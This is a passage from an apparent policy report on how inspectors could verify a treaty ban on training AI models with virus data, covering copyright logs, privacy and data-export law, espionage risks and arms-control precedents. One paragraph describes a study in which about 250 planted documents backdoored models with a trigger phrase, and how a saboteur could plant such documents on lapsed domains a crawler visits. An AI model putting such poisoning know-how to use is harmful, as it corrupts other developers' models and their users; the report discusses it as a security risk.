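Rightsholders would object even to the narrower version. The European Publishers Council (2026), in *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense*, asks how publishers can enforce their rights without the information to establish whether and how an AI service used their work. In its view, the lack of evidence in the Like Company case doesn't prove that Google left the articles out. If a law required developers to record what they copied but withheld those records from the affected rightsholders, the council would see it as protecting infringement.

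That objection is fair, but the narrower limit would leave publishers with every source of evidence they have today. They would lose only the new evidence that inspection creates, which might not exist if developers blocked the custody law to avoid copyright claims. Foreign courts would not have to respect an American limit, so a treaty would have to commit each participating state to its own limit.

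Lawmakers could instead create a safe harbour that reduces the liability of developers that keep an honest log. They could limit damages to $750 per registered work, which would cut the maximum exposure in the example from $75 billion to $375 million. Owners would get some money without a long fight over whether the infringement was wilful, but those with strong claims would give up most of what they might otherwise win. When the US government supported OpenAI's fair use argument, The New York Times accused it of siding with AI companies at creators' expense, so the newspaper would be unlikely to accept such a limit.

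A narrower safe harbour, covering only copies kept for inspection, is harder to oppose. Developers may need to keep copies of their training data so that inspectors can search it later, but Judge Alsup held Anthropic liable for keeping pirated books in a general library, and the Bartz settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the original pirated files. A custody law should say whether a developer may keep a sealed copy solely for inspection, and when the developer must delete it.

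A developer faces little legal risk from a log of works it has licensed. Licensing 500,000 books at $3,000 each would cost as much as the Bartz settlement, but a licence could also cover future training, which the settlement does not. Licensing some works can make it harder to defend copying the rest, because a plaintiff's lawyer can cite the price the developer paid. In *ROSS*, the court counted the market for licences against the company that had copied without one. Developers can't negotiate a licence for every web page, so licences would probably cover large publishers and rights societies such as GEMA long before they covered every blogger.

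Instead of titles and addresses, a log could contain only fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from each file. Anyone with an identical file can still calculate the same code and look for it in the log. Library Genesis, one of the libraries in the Bartz case, already lists its files by such codes, so a plaintiff could compare the two lists in minutes.

Adding a secret random number to each file before calculating its code prevents this comparison. The log then commits the developer to a fixed set of files without revealing what they are. A court could still order the developer to reveal the random numbers or search its own files, so the method protects against leaks and speculative searches for evidence more than against a well-supported lawsuit.

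A log of this kind could be enough for the biological ban if inspectors could also search the data. They would confirm that the data matched the commitments, search it for virus genomes and keep the list of matches, without recording the title or source of any novel. Only biological data would need a detailed history. This approach would not work for a rule requiring developers to use only licensed material, because the verifier would have to check the same facts that copyright owners want to know.

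## Whether inspectors may lawfully see personal data

A training corpus contains information about millions of people. Privacy law protects those people and can stop even a willing developer from showing data to an inspector.

### What a corpus reveals about people

Most of the personal data in a corpus comes from the open web. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators and advises on how to apply the law. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) name public registers, news sites, social media, forums and blogs as typical sources. A name or photograph identifies someone directly, but a few details about a village's only vet could identify her too. A developer that lets its crawler follow links freely may not be able to tell exactly whose data it holds.

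Some developers also train on conversations with chatbots, which can be more intimate because people ask about a diagnosis or paste in a letter from their lawyer. Developers may also license medical or financial records, usually without names and under contracts that forbid them to identify anyone or pass the records on. Even the viral genomes in the treaty example can come with personal data, since genome databases often record the age, sex and location of the patient who supplied the sample.

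The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates the "processing" of personal data, which includes consulting it and making it available to someone else. When an inspector opens a file of personal data on the developer's screen, the developer is disclosing the data and the inspector is consulting it, even if nobody copies it, so each needs a legal justification. The GDPR applies to developers established in the EU and to many others that serve people there, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

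The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its medical privacy rules mainly bind hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and allow them to give records to agencies that oversee health care. An American inspector would therefore face fewer legal obstacles at home than in Europe.

### Whether the GDPR would allow an inspection

The developer first needs a legal basis for disclosing the data. The most secure one is a legal obligation, but it has to come from EU law or the law of a member state, so a Californian statute or a Chinese government order would not count. If the EU wrote the biological treaty's inspections into its own law, a developer in Paris could rely on that law, and the verifier could rely on its official duties.

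Without such a law, the developer could argue that it has a legitimate interest in proving compliance. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets three conditions. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, the developer must need to process the data to pursue it, and it must not be outweighed by the rights of the people concerned. Proving that a model was not trained on data about dangerous viruses should satisfy the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because processing is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. If software can search the corpus and return only the matches, the developer would struggle to justify letting inspectors browse it. For the third, regulators consider what people could reasonably expect, and someone who wrote on a forum in 2012 probably would not expect a treaty inspector to read the post.

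Stricter rules cover sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, politics or sexuality, which companies may process only under listed exceptions. In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's top court ruled that when a company collects sensitive and other data together in bulk and can't separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under these rules. Almost any large web corpus would contain such an item. The EDPB's draft is more lenient towards developers that try to keep sensitive data out. It suggests that they may be able to rely on an earlier ruling about search engines for the small amount that gets through.

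That would help a developer defend its collection of the corpus, but an inspector would need an exception too. The GDPR has one for laws that serve a substantial public interest and another for laws that protect against serious cross-border health threats. A ban on training with data about pandemic viruses fits the second exception well, but a limit on synthetic data does not, so inspectors enforcing that limit would have to rely on the first or avoid sensitive data altogether.

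The GDPR also limits the purposes for which anyone may use personal data. A developer that collected web pages to train a model would be using them for a new purpose if it showed them to an inspector. It may do this if the two purposes are compatible, or if EU or national law authorises the disclosure for an aim such as public security. The same limit applies to the verifier, so an inspector looking for viruses couldn't pass a suspicious blog post to the tax office without separate legal authority.

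The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, so an inspection that counted as research could avoid this limit. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) sets out six factors that the EDPB has published for recognising genuine research. They include results that others can scrutinise and an aim of adding to society's general knowledge. A confidential check on whether one company obeyed a rule has neither, although a university that tested inspection methods and published its findings might qualify.

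Even when access is lawful, the principle of data minimisation restricts what the inspector may see. In the treaty example, the search program could show a matching genome and leave out the patient's age and location. If inspectors had to read a random sample, the program could replace names and email addresses with invented ones, as the EDPB suggests for training sets. But a masked document no longer matches its fingerprint in the custody log, so the program would have to check the fingerprint before masking the text, and both sides would have to trust it to do so.

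Some results may contain no personal data for the verifier. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's top court accepted that the same records can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people in them and anonymous for a recipient that can't. The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 build on this ruling. According to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), the assessment depends on whether someone could single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about a person. A count of matching genomes would normally be anonymous, but a blog post with the author's name removed would not, because anyone could find the original by searching for a sentence from it.

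Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026) explains that the EDPB's draft would require a company handling data on a developer's instructions to treat it as personal whenever the developer could identify the people in it. An auditor hired by the developer on those terms would therefore have to follow the GDPR even for data that an independent verifier could treat as anonymous. The article calls this distinction hard to justify, and the EDPB may yet change it.

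The GDPR restricts sending personal data outside the EU, including to international organisations. Letting someone outside the EU view the data remotely counts as sending it. It is less clear whether the rules apply when an employee of a foreign agency views the data on a visit to Paris, but the developer would be unwise to assume that they don't.

The European Commission can approve a country's privacy protections, which makes it easier to send personal data there. It has not approved China's, and its approval for the United States covers companies that join a certification scheme, not federal agencies. Without an approval, a binding agreement between public authorities can provide the required protection. EU law also allows transfers for important reasons of public interest, but regulators expect companies to use this exception sparingly, so it would be a weak justification for routine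 inspections. The safest arrangement under the treaty would be for an EU authority to run the search and send the foreign verifier only the number of matches.

So EU lawmakers could resolve most of these problems with a statute that says who may inspect, what they may see and why. They have already done this for other inspectors. Privacy regulators can demand all the personal data they need for their work, and the AI Act will give national authorities access to training datasets for high-risk systems. The EDPB wants privacy regulators to check whether a developer's documentation lists the web addresses of its sources, which would be a large part of a custody log. The details of how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together are less clear, and the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes guidance on them as work in progress.

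### Deleting people from a permanent record

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some cases, such as when a company collected it unlawfully. Regulators can also order erasure themselves. According to the EDPB, they may require a developer to delete part of a dataset or, if that is impossible and the order is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. Erasure may conflict with keeping a custody log, which is useful only if nobody can alter it later.

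If the log records web addresses, it contains personal data too, because the address of a social media profile often includes the owner's name. Replacing addresses and documents with fingerprints solves part of the problem. The EDPB has considered a similar case, the blockchain, a shared record that users can add to but can't easily change. 2B Advice's *Blockchain and GDPR* (2025) describes a 2025 EDPB draft that advised organisations to keep personal data off the blockchain and store only fingerprints or commitments there.

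An ordinary fingerprint is not enough, though, because outsiders can guess what it stands for. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and one modern graphics card can fingerprint them all in seconds. The secret random numbers described earlier would make such guessing impractical.

Suppose a woman asks a developer to erase her blog post. The developer deletes the post and its random number, and the log keeps a string of characters that nobody can connect with her. If the log has a separate fingerprint for each document, the verifier can still check all the other documents.

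Whether this satisfies the law is unsettled. The EDPB published its final blockchain guidelines in July 2026, but Slaughter and May complains in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* that they don't explain when fingerprinting makes data anonymous. Encrypting the data and keeping it forever would be riskier. The EDPB warned in its draft, quoted in PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines*, that even perfect encryption "will be overtaken by time".

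A developer could also use erasure to hide forbidden documents. If it deletes 1,000 documents and says that people asked it to, the log shows that those documents existed but not what they contained. The 39 forbidden documents in the earlier sampling example would easily fit among them. The verifier could prevent this by searching each document before the developer may delete it and adding a signed result to the log. However, it couldn't search the deleted documents again if scientists later identified another dangerous virus.

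Lawmakers could instead require developers to keep a sealed copy of their training data, since the GDPR lets a company refuse to erase personal data when EU or national law obliges it to keep that data. But they would have to show that this requirement is proportionate. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's top court struck down a law that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's calls and messages for up to two years. A duty to keep whole training corpora indefinitely could be struck down too.

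A custody log would in one respect help the people whose data a developer holds. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) points out that EU law assumes a company knows what data it has collected, while the EDPB concedes that a company using an unrestricted crawler may not. A developer that built a search tool for inspectors could also use it to find the woman's post when she asked. But deleting the post from the corpus would not remove what a trained model had learned from it, which the EDPB also accepts, according to the article.

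### Chinese and American limits on foreign inspectors

China restricts foreign access more directly. Article 36 of its Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. It covers every kind of data, so it would apply to a virus genome or a table of mixture shares. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law repeats the ban for personal information. Neither article sets a minimum quantity, so sharing even a single record with these bodies requires approval.

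Neither law defines a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. A US agency that could fine a developer for what it found would count as one under most readings. An international agency that only reports whether states are keeping a treaty is harder to count as one, particularly if China is a member. But a developer in Beijing would take a serious risk by relying on that argument, since breaking Article 36 can lead to fines of up to five million yuan and the loss of its business licence.

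An agency covered by neither article would still face China's ordinary rules on exporting data. A company must pass a government security review if, in a year, it will send abroad sensitive personal information about 10,000 or more people, or other personal information about more than a million. Under official guidance, letting a foreign organisation view data stored in China counts as sending it abroad.

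These laws leave the decision to the Chinese government. Both articles require the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests according to the treaties China has joined, so China could approve inspections in the biological treaty itself. The laws are a much bigger obstacle to a foreign regulator acting alone. If the EU's AI Office asked a Chinese developer for documents about its training data, the developer might have to choose between breaking EU law and breaking Chinese law.

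China has given this kind of approval before. For years it prevented the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, from fully inspecting the Chinese auditors of companies listed in New York. An agreement in August 2022 included special procedures for personal information, and under it the regulator's inspectors examined complete audit files in Hong Kong that autumn. China agreed only after Congress threatened to remove about 200 Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

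Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule (28 CFR Part 202) has restricted access to Americans' sensitive data by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and by people and companies with certain ties to them. The rule applies above a threshold for each kind of data, such as 100 people for genomes and 10,000 for health or financial data, even if names are removed. Text from websites that anyone can read freely is generally exempt, so the rule would affect user conversations and licensed records more than scraped pages.

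A Chinese official who inspected an American developer would fall under the rule. China's membership in an international agency in Vienna would not by itself bring the agency under the rule, but a member of its staff who lived in China could be covered. The rule applies only to certain dealings, such as selling or licensing data, hiring employees and paying for services. A legally required inspection for which the developer pays nothing does not obviously fit any of these. Hiring a Chinese auditing firm would be a contract for services, which the rule allows under federal security requirements unless the contract gives the firm access to bulk human genetic data.

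A treaty would remove most of the remaining doubt, because the rule exempts transfers that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises, according to the University of Washington's advice to researchers, *Exempt Data Transactions*. The rule also exempts the official business of the US government. Both exemptions were still in the regulations in May 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Subpart E—Exempt Transactions*. The rule would therefore matter most if an American and a Chinese company arranged to inspect each other without their governments. Even using a verifier from a friendly country may involve some paperwork, because companies may have to monitor where data goes after they send it abroad, as Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) warns.

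### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

An American court has had to decide how much privacy should limit outsiders' access to an AI company's data, in this case users' conversations with ChatGPT rather than a training corpus. The newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted the conversations so they could analyse how the chatbot used news content and how often it attributed false statements to the papers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

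In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve its logs, including conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its retention policies. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), OpenAI later proposed a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations, but then wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider.

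District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. He found that she had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the conversations. According to National Law Review, she had relied on three safeguards: OpenAI would produce 20 million conversations instead of tens of billions, it would remove identifying details, and a court order would restrict how the newspapers could use the conversations.

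The ruling suggests that an American judge would let outsiders see even very private material under strict conditions. Most web pages in a corpus are less private than a chat about someone's marriage, so the privacy objection to inspecting a corpus may be weaker, though not all the safeguards would carry over. The sample was at most about 0.2% of the conversations, enough to study how a chatbot usually behaves. A verifier of the biological ban can't rely on a sample, so it would have to protect people by limiting what inspectors see.

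European law might also have led to a different result. OpenAI argued that the court should have chosen its less burdensome proposal, but Judge Stein disagreed. Under the GDPR, a less intrusive method that works equally well is a reason to forbid the more intrusive one. The newspapers could reply that OpenAI's method would not have worked equally well, because conversations that did not reproduce their articles might help them answer OpenAI's fair use defence. An inspector looking for virus genomes has no similar need for the documents that don't match, as long as the verifier controls the search.

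### Whether developers use privacy as an excuse

Some of the duties described above forbid inspection until a government acts, while others only affect how it is done.

| Duty | Effect on an inspection | Who could remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: legal basis, and the ban on using sensitive data | Forbids access that no legal basis or exception covers | EU or national lawmakers |
| GDPR: minimisation | Requires safeguards | The developer and the verifier |
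| GDPR: transfers abroad | Forbids them without approved protections | The EU and the other state or agency |
| GDPR: erasure | Limits how long data stays searchable | The developer, through the design of the log |
| China: Articles 36 and 41 | Forbid access by foreign enforcement bodies without approval | The Chinese government |
| US: 28 CFR Part 202 | Forbids or restricts some commercial dealings | The US government, by treaty or statute |

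The ChatGPT dispute gives some support to the charge that companies invoke privacy to avoid scrutiny. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), Judge Wang said again in December that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, since identifying details had been removed and the court had issued a protective order. OpenAI's proposal would also have let it decide which conversations its opponents saw. Still, users had a real interest in the outcome, because details in a conversation can identify someone even after the names are removed, so OpenAI may have been protecting them as well as its case.

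A verifier could test whether a developer's privacy objections are sincere by offering to run the search on the developer's own machines, hide names and take away only the matches. This would meet most objections based on data minimisation. A developer that already pays contractors to read and rate users' conversations could hardly claim that no outsider may see the data, although those contractors work under its instructions and a verifier would not.

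The law could currently require a developer in Paris to turn away a Chinese inspector, because no EU statute yet authorises inspections under a treaty like the one in the example. If lawmakers proposed such a statute, the developer's motives for refusing would be easier to judge, because a company worried only about privacy would have little reason to oppose it.

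## Whether foreign inspectors could be kept from spying

Under the biological treaty, each state would have to admit inspectors from its main rival, or from an agency that its rival helps to run. Some inspectors might also work for an intelligence service. The damage a spy could do depends on what inspectors see and how much they can take home.

### What an inspector could take

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, fills roughly 60 terabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take five and a half days. Text compresses to perhaps a third of its original size, so the whole corpus would fit on one or two large hard drives. An inspector who could plug a drive into the storage system for long enough could take everything. But an inspector at a locked terminal that releases at most 10 megabytes of results a day would need more than 16,000 years to extract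 the full 60 terabytes.

That limit would not protect the training recipe, which includes the share of each type of data, the filter rules and the order of training. An inspector could memorise a page of the most valuable details and write them down after leaving.

An inspector could also work out part of the recipe without seeing it. Suppose the verifier's program answers only yes or no, and inspectors may ask whether code makes up more than a given share of the data. Each answer can halve the range of possible shares, so $n$ questions can narrow it to $100/2^n$ percentage points. Ten questions would narrow the range for code to about 0.1 points, and 200 would do the same for each of 20 sources.

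A program that only counts matches with a list of forbidden material is harder to exploit, but an inspector could still slip a sentence from the obscure archive of repair manuals into the list and see whether the count went up. The developer can't read the list first, because the list is itself sensitive. A partial solution is a program that accepts only long strings of the four letters that represent DNA, since these can't be used to test for repair manuals. To search for written papers about viruses, the two states would still need someone they both trust to vet the list.

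### What else inspectors could learn

Inspectors who interview staff find out who designed the data pipeline, and perhaps who is unhappy or in debt. An intelligence service could try to recruit those people. To check that nobody has altered the records, inspectors also need to know where the developer stores its data, who can change it and how the system logs those changes, which is information a hacker would also want.

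Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that someone monitoring a large cluster of chips could learn how quickly a state can bring computing into use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. If a developer uses the same data centre to train models for its country's armed forces, an inspector who opens the wrong folder might see military data. Daley adds that states have to consider what a rival with better AI could infer from stored inspection records years later.

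A list of sources would also help a saboteur. In experiments published in 2025 by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, about 250 planted documents were enough to make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. A saboteur who knew which websites a developer's crawler visits could buy a lapsed domain and plant documents there before the next crawl. A list of suppliers would show the saboteur which smaller, less well-defended companies to break into.

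### An engineer who took Google's secrets

AI companies already risk theft by their own staff. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, began uploading confidential files to his personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He took designs for Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described how to build and run machines that train AI models, not the training data.

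During this time Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese company, and he later founded his own. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated that claimed experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China so that he would appear to be at the office.

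In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. The US government then sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing.

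A foreign inspector would have less opportunity to steal than Ding, who had almost a year, his own account on Google's network and no escort. But the inspector would also risk less punishment, because arms-control treaties usually give inspectors immunities similar to those of diplomats. A state that caught one stealing could probably only expel them. Prosecutors couldn't tie Ding to the Chinese government even with more than 2,000 pages of stolen documents as evidence, and a recipe that an inspector had memorised would be harder still to trace.

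The host state has to prevent theft, because it can do little after a theft has happened. States have faced this problem in arms control for decades and have sometimes solved it.

### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking that states obey. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added one. In 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, proposed a 218-page compromise under which states would declare certain facilities and an international body would visit some of them. The United States rejected it on 25 July, and the talks then collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

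The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave his government's reasons in a speech published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said that visits would endanger trade secrets because even ordinary-looking facts can be valuable in biotechnology. A plant's total capacity suggests the size of its market and its likely profits, and the layout of its equipment may explain why it is more efficient than its competitors.

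The draft let companies withhold such information, but Mahley thought this would not work. Companies would have to withhold so much that they might look guilty, and inspectors could still infer secrets from what remained visible. A competitor or hostile state could then make a false accusation, which the company could refute only by revealing what it had hidden. An AI developer that masked most of its pipeline might likewise have trouble showing that the masked parts contained no viruses.

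Commercial secrecy was only one of the American objections, and perhaps not the decisive one. Mahley also argued that inspections would not find cheaters. Thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant to the convention, and they kept changing. His government had considered even the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that they would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. If that was right, better protection for trade secrets could not have saved the protocol.

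The United States also had the largest declared programme of defence against biological weapons and did not want to reveal its weak points. Some governments wanted the protocol to abolish separate export controls on biological materials, but Washington considered those controls essential. One delegation wanted to delete all the draft's references to confidential commercial information, saying that only a few advanced countries cared about it.

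Other participants disagreed with the American assessment. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, they thought the draft was flawed but struck a reasonable balance between intrusive inspections and protecting secrets. Some wanted to adopt it without the United States, but Tóth saw little point in a protocol that left out one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the US decision to reject the draft a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have deadlocked anyway, because some states had wanted to weaken the convention all along.

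Many negotiators had taken the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model. Mahley replied that the ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, which inspectors can recognise because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive, whereas almost any sizeable biology laboratory could do some weapons work. Of Mahley's arguments, this is the most useful for assessing a ban on training data.

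Training a large AI model is more like making those chemicals, because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity in one or a few places. Retraining a finished model on a small set of virus data is more like biology, since a developer could do it on a few machines in an ordinary office. Inspectors could therefore find the sites of large training runs fairly easily, but would struggle to find every place where someone might later retrain a model.

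### Hiding equipment and counting covered warheads

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a state admit foreign inspectors without showing them everything. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can demand a challenge inspection at almost any site on short notice. The inspected state may then use managed access, a set of agreed limits on what the inspectors see.

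Under these rules the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, and in exceptional cases it may let only one inspector into a particular area. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way.

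The rule on samples is close to what the biological treaty needs. Inspectors would learn about as little from a search program that reported only listed sequences as from a chemical test that reported only listed chemicals. A state can also reject individual inspectors, but only before an inspection is announced.

When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate added a condition that no sample taken in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory. An equivalent rule for AI would keep the training data on the developer's machines during every test. Congress also allowed companies to sue the US government for harm caused by the international inspectors, including the loss of trade secrets. Developers could ask for the same remedy against leaks by foreign inspectors.

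Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, but by 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the protections of managed access would work against a government that was trying to hide something.

New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, used a simpler method. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts showed them its front section with a separate cover over each warhead. The inspectors could check the declaration by counting the covered objects, without learning what a warhead looked like. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

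The two countries carried out 328 inspections this way. The pandemic interrupted them in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The covers had worked, but the treaty ended because relations between the two governments collapsed.

A commitment to a dataset could serve as a cover, because it fixes the contents without revealing them. But New START inspectors checked one missile at a time, which would eventually catch a state that loaded extra warheads onto many of its missiles. Random samples are poor at finding rare documents, so inspectors of training data would have to search the hidden contents of the whole dataset.

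### American spying through UN inspections in Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A UN commission called UNSCOM had the right to inspect any site in the country. Most of its experts were on loan from governments, including those that had just fought Iraq.

Iraq hid weapons and documents, so UNSCOM used intelligence from governments to find them. From 1996, its inspectors also recorded the radio traffic of the Iraqi units that were moving the hidden material. UNSCOM could not decode all of the recordings itself, so it relied on a few governments, including the United States. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so recordings made to find missiles could also help someone find and kill him.

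In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had eavesdropped on the Iraqi military for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. It had used equipment hidden in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the report showed that the accusation was at least partly right.

The inspections had already ended in December 1998, when the inspectors left Iraq shortly before American and British aircraft bombed it. The targets included the security forces that UNSCOM had been studying. UN inspectors returned almost four years later under a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees rather than on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, was willing to accept intelligence from governments but not to give them information in return.

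Inspectors' equipment can also be used for spying, as the camera relays were in Iraq. A device that records the data passing between AI chips could pose the same risk. The host state could reduce this risk by having the inspecting state supply several identical devices, then choosing one at random to install and taking another apart. It could also insist that the device have no transmitter and that host staff review each result before it leaves the building. The inspecting state would need a way to be sure that the host had not altered the installed device.

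Iraq accepted inspections anywhere in the country because it had lost a war and was under economic sanctions. Neither the United States nor China would accept similar terms for its AI developers.

### Where training data fits

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) propose that whether states can inspect a technology depends on two of its features. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

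States need more intrusive inspections to catch cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If a technology is widely used, each inspection also exposes more information unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies by these two features.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects for agreement, as with long-range ballistic missiles | Agreement is possible if inspections are limited, as with warships and aircraft |
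| Hard to tell apart | Agreement is possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" where agreements almost always fail, as with drones and cyber weapons |

Close inspection is riskier when a technology is integrated into many other products. A reactor that generates electricity can look much like one that produces material for bombs, so inspectors need close access. States can accept this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks, aircraft or car factories. Inspecting a drone factory could reveal more, since the same engines and electronics go into many other products.

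Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that are only components of weapons, so their study does not cover training data, but their two features can still be applied to it. For the biological treaty, the question would be how easily a verifier can tell permitted data from forbidden data.

From outside a data centre, a verifier can't tell civilian training from military training. Vaynman and Volpe say slow conversion from civilian to military use helps inspectors, but a developer can switch from novels to virus genomes in seconds by changing a file name. With access to the files, a verifier could recognise DNA sequences much more easily than paraphrased papers and synthetic text.

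A general training corpus is also about as integrated as a technology can be. The developer uses it to train a model that may write software, answer customers' questions and help military planners. Making another copy costs almost nothing. An inspector who could read the whole corpus would learn about the company's whole business. A general corpus therefore belongs in the dead zone if inspectors have to read it themselves.

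The two states could try to make the forbidden data easier to recognise by defining the ban as a list of sequences and leaving out vaguer categories such as "dangerous biological knowledge". They could also separate biological data from everything else. If developers had to keep all of it in one store, inspectors could examine that store closely, as they examine nuclear plants, while software checked that the rest of the corpus contained none.

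Both changes have drawbacks. A narrow list misses dangerous material that nobody thought to include, and separate storage helps only if the software check of the main corpus is reliable. Daley would also require that the inspected state be able to confirm what the monitoring system has collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability" and considers it unproven against a determined government.

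Daley also expects each side's demands to intensify the other's. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less sure that the state is complying. The rival's politicians then demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Improvements in AI could speed up this cycle, because better analysis extracts more secrets from the same data.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. Almost all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Baker concludes that secrecy concerns about AI could become similarly manageable, provided that researchers first develop secure ways to inspect chips. He notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker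 ones. The two superpowers, for example, allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

His argument is about checking how chips are used, which reveals less than letting inspectors read the training data. It applies to training data only if the chips or the software can show what the data contained without revealing anything else.

### Who would do the inspecting

If two rival countries agreed to inspections, the inspectors would probably work for the rival government. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) uses an Uppsala University database of inspection arrangements in arms-control agreements signed between 1959 and 2015. In agreements between two parties, the parties' own inspectors did the work in 58 of 61 arrangements. In agreements among several states, they did it in 53% of arrangements, and international bodies did the rest.

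The United States and the Soviet Union usually accepted inspectors from each other, the country with the strongest motive to spy. Each could tolerate this because it sent its own inspectors in return and could expel visitors who misbehaved. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes one of the closest arrangements. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

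But those inspectors were there to check what came out of the gates, so they did not need to walk along the production line or read the engineers' notes. Training data has no such gate, since a developer can copy it into a training run without anything leaving the building. The nearest equivalent would be a software checkpoint that all training data must pass through, and the verifier would have to be sure that nothing could bypass it.

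International inspectors become more important when one state accuses another. Chennery and colleagues found that international bodies did the inspecting in 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections, but in only 21% of all arrangements in the database. They also tended to have access to a wider area, while the parties' own inspectors looked closely at particular items. Both studies came out of a short research event in April 2026, and their counts cover only agreements that states reached, so they can't show which inspections states refused to discuss.

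An international agency would have less reason than a rival government to steal a developer's training data methods, but it might leak them to companies more easily. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. The agency that inspects chemical plants also makes its staff leave after seven years. An AI inspector who knew several developers' methods would have a strong reason to join one of them, so the agency would need rules on where its former inspectors may work and enough money to compensate them for those restrictions.

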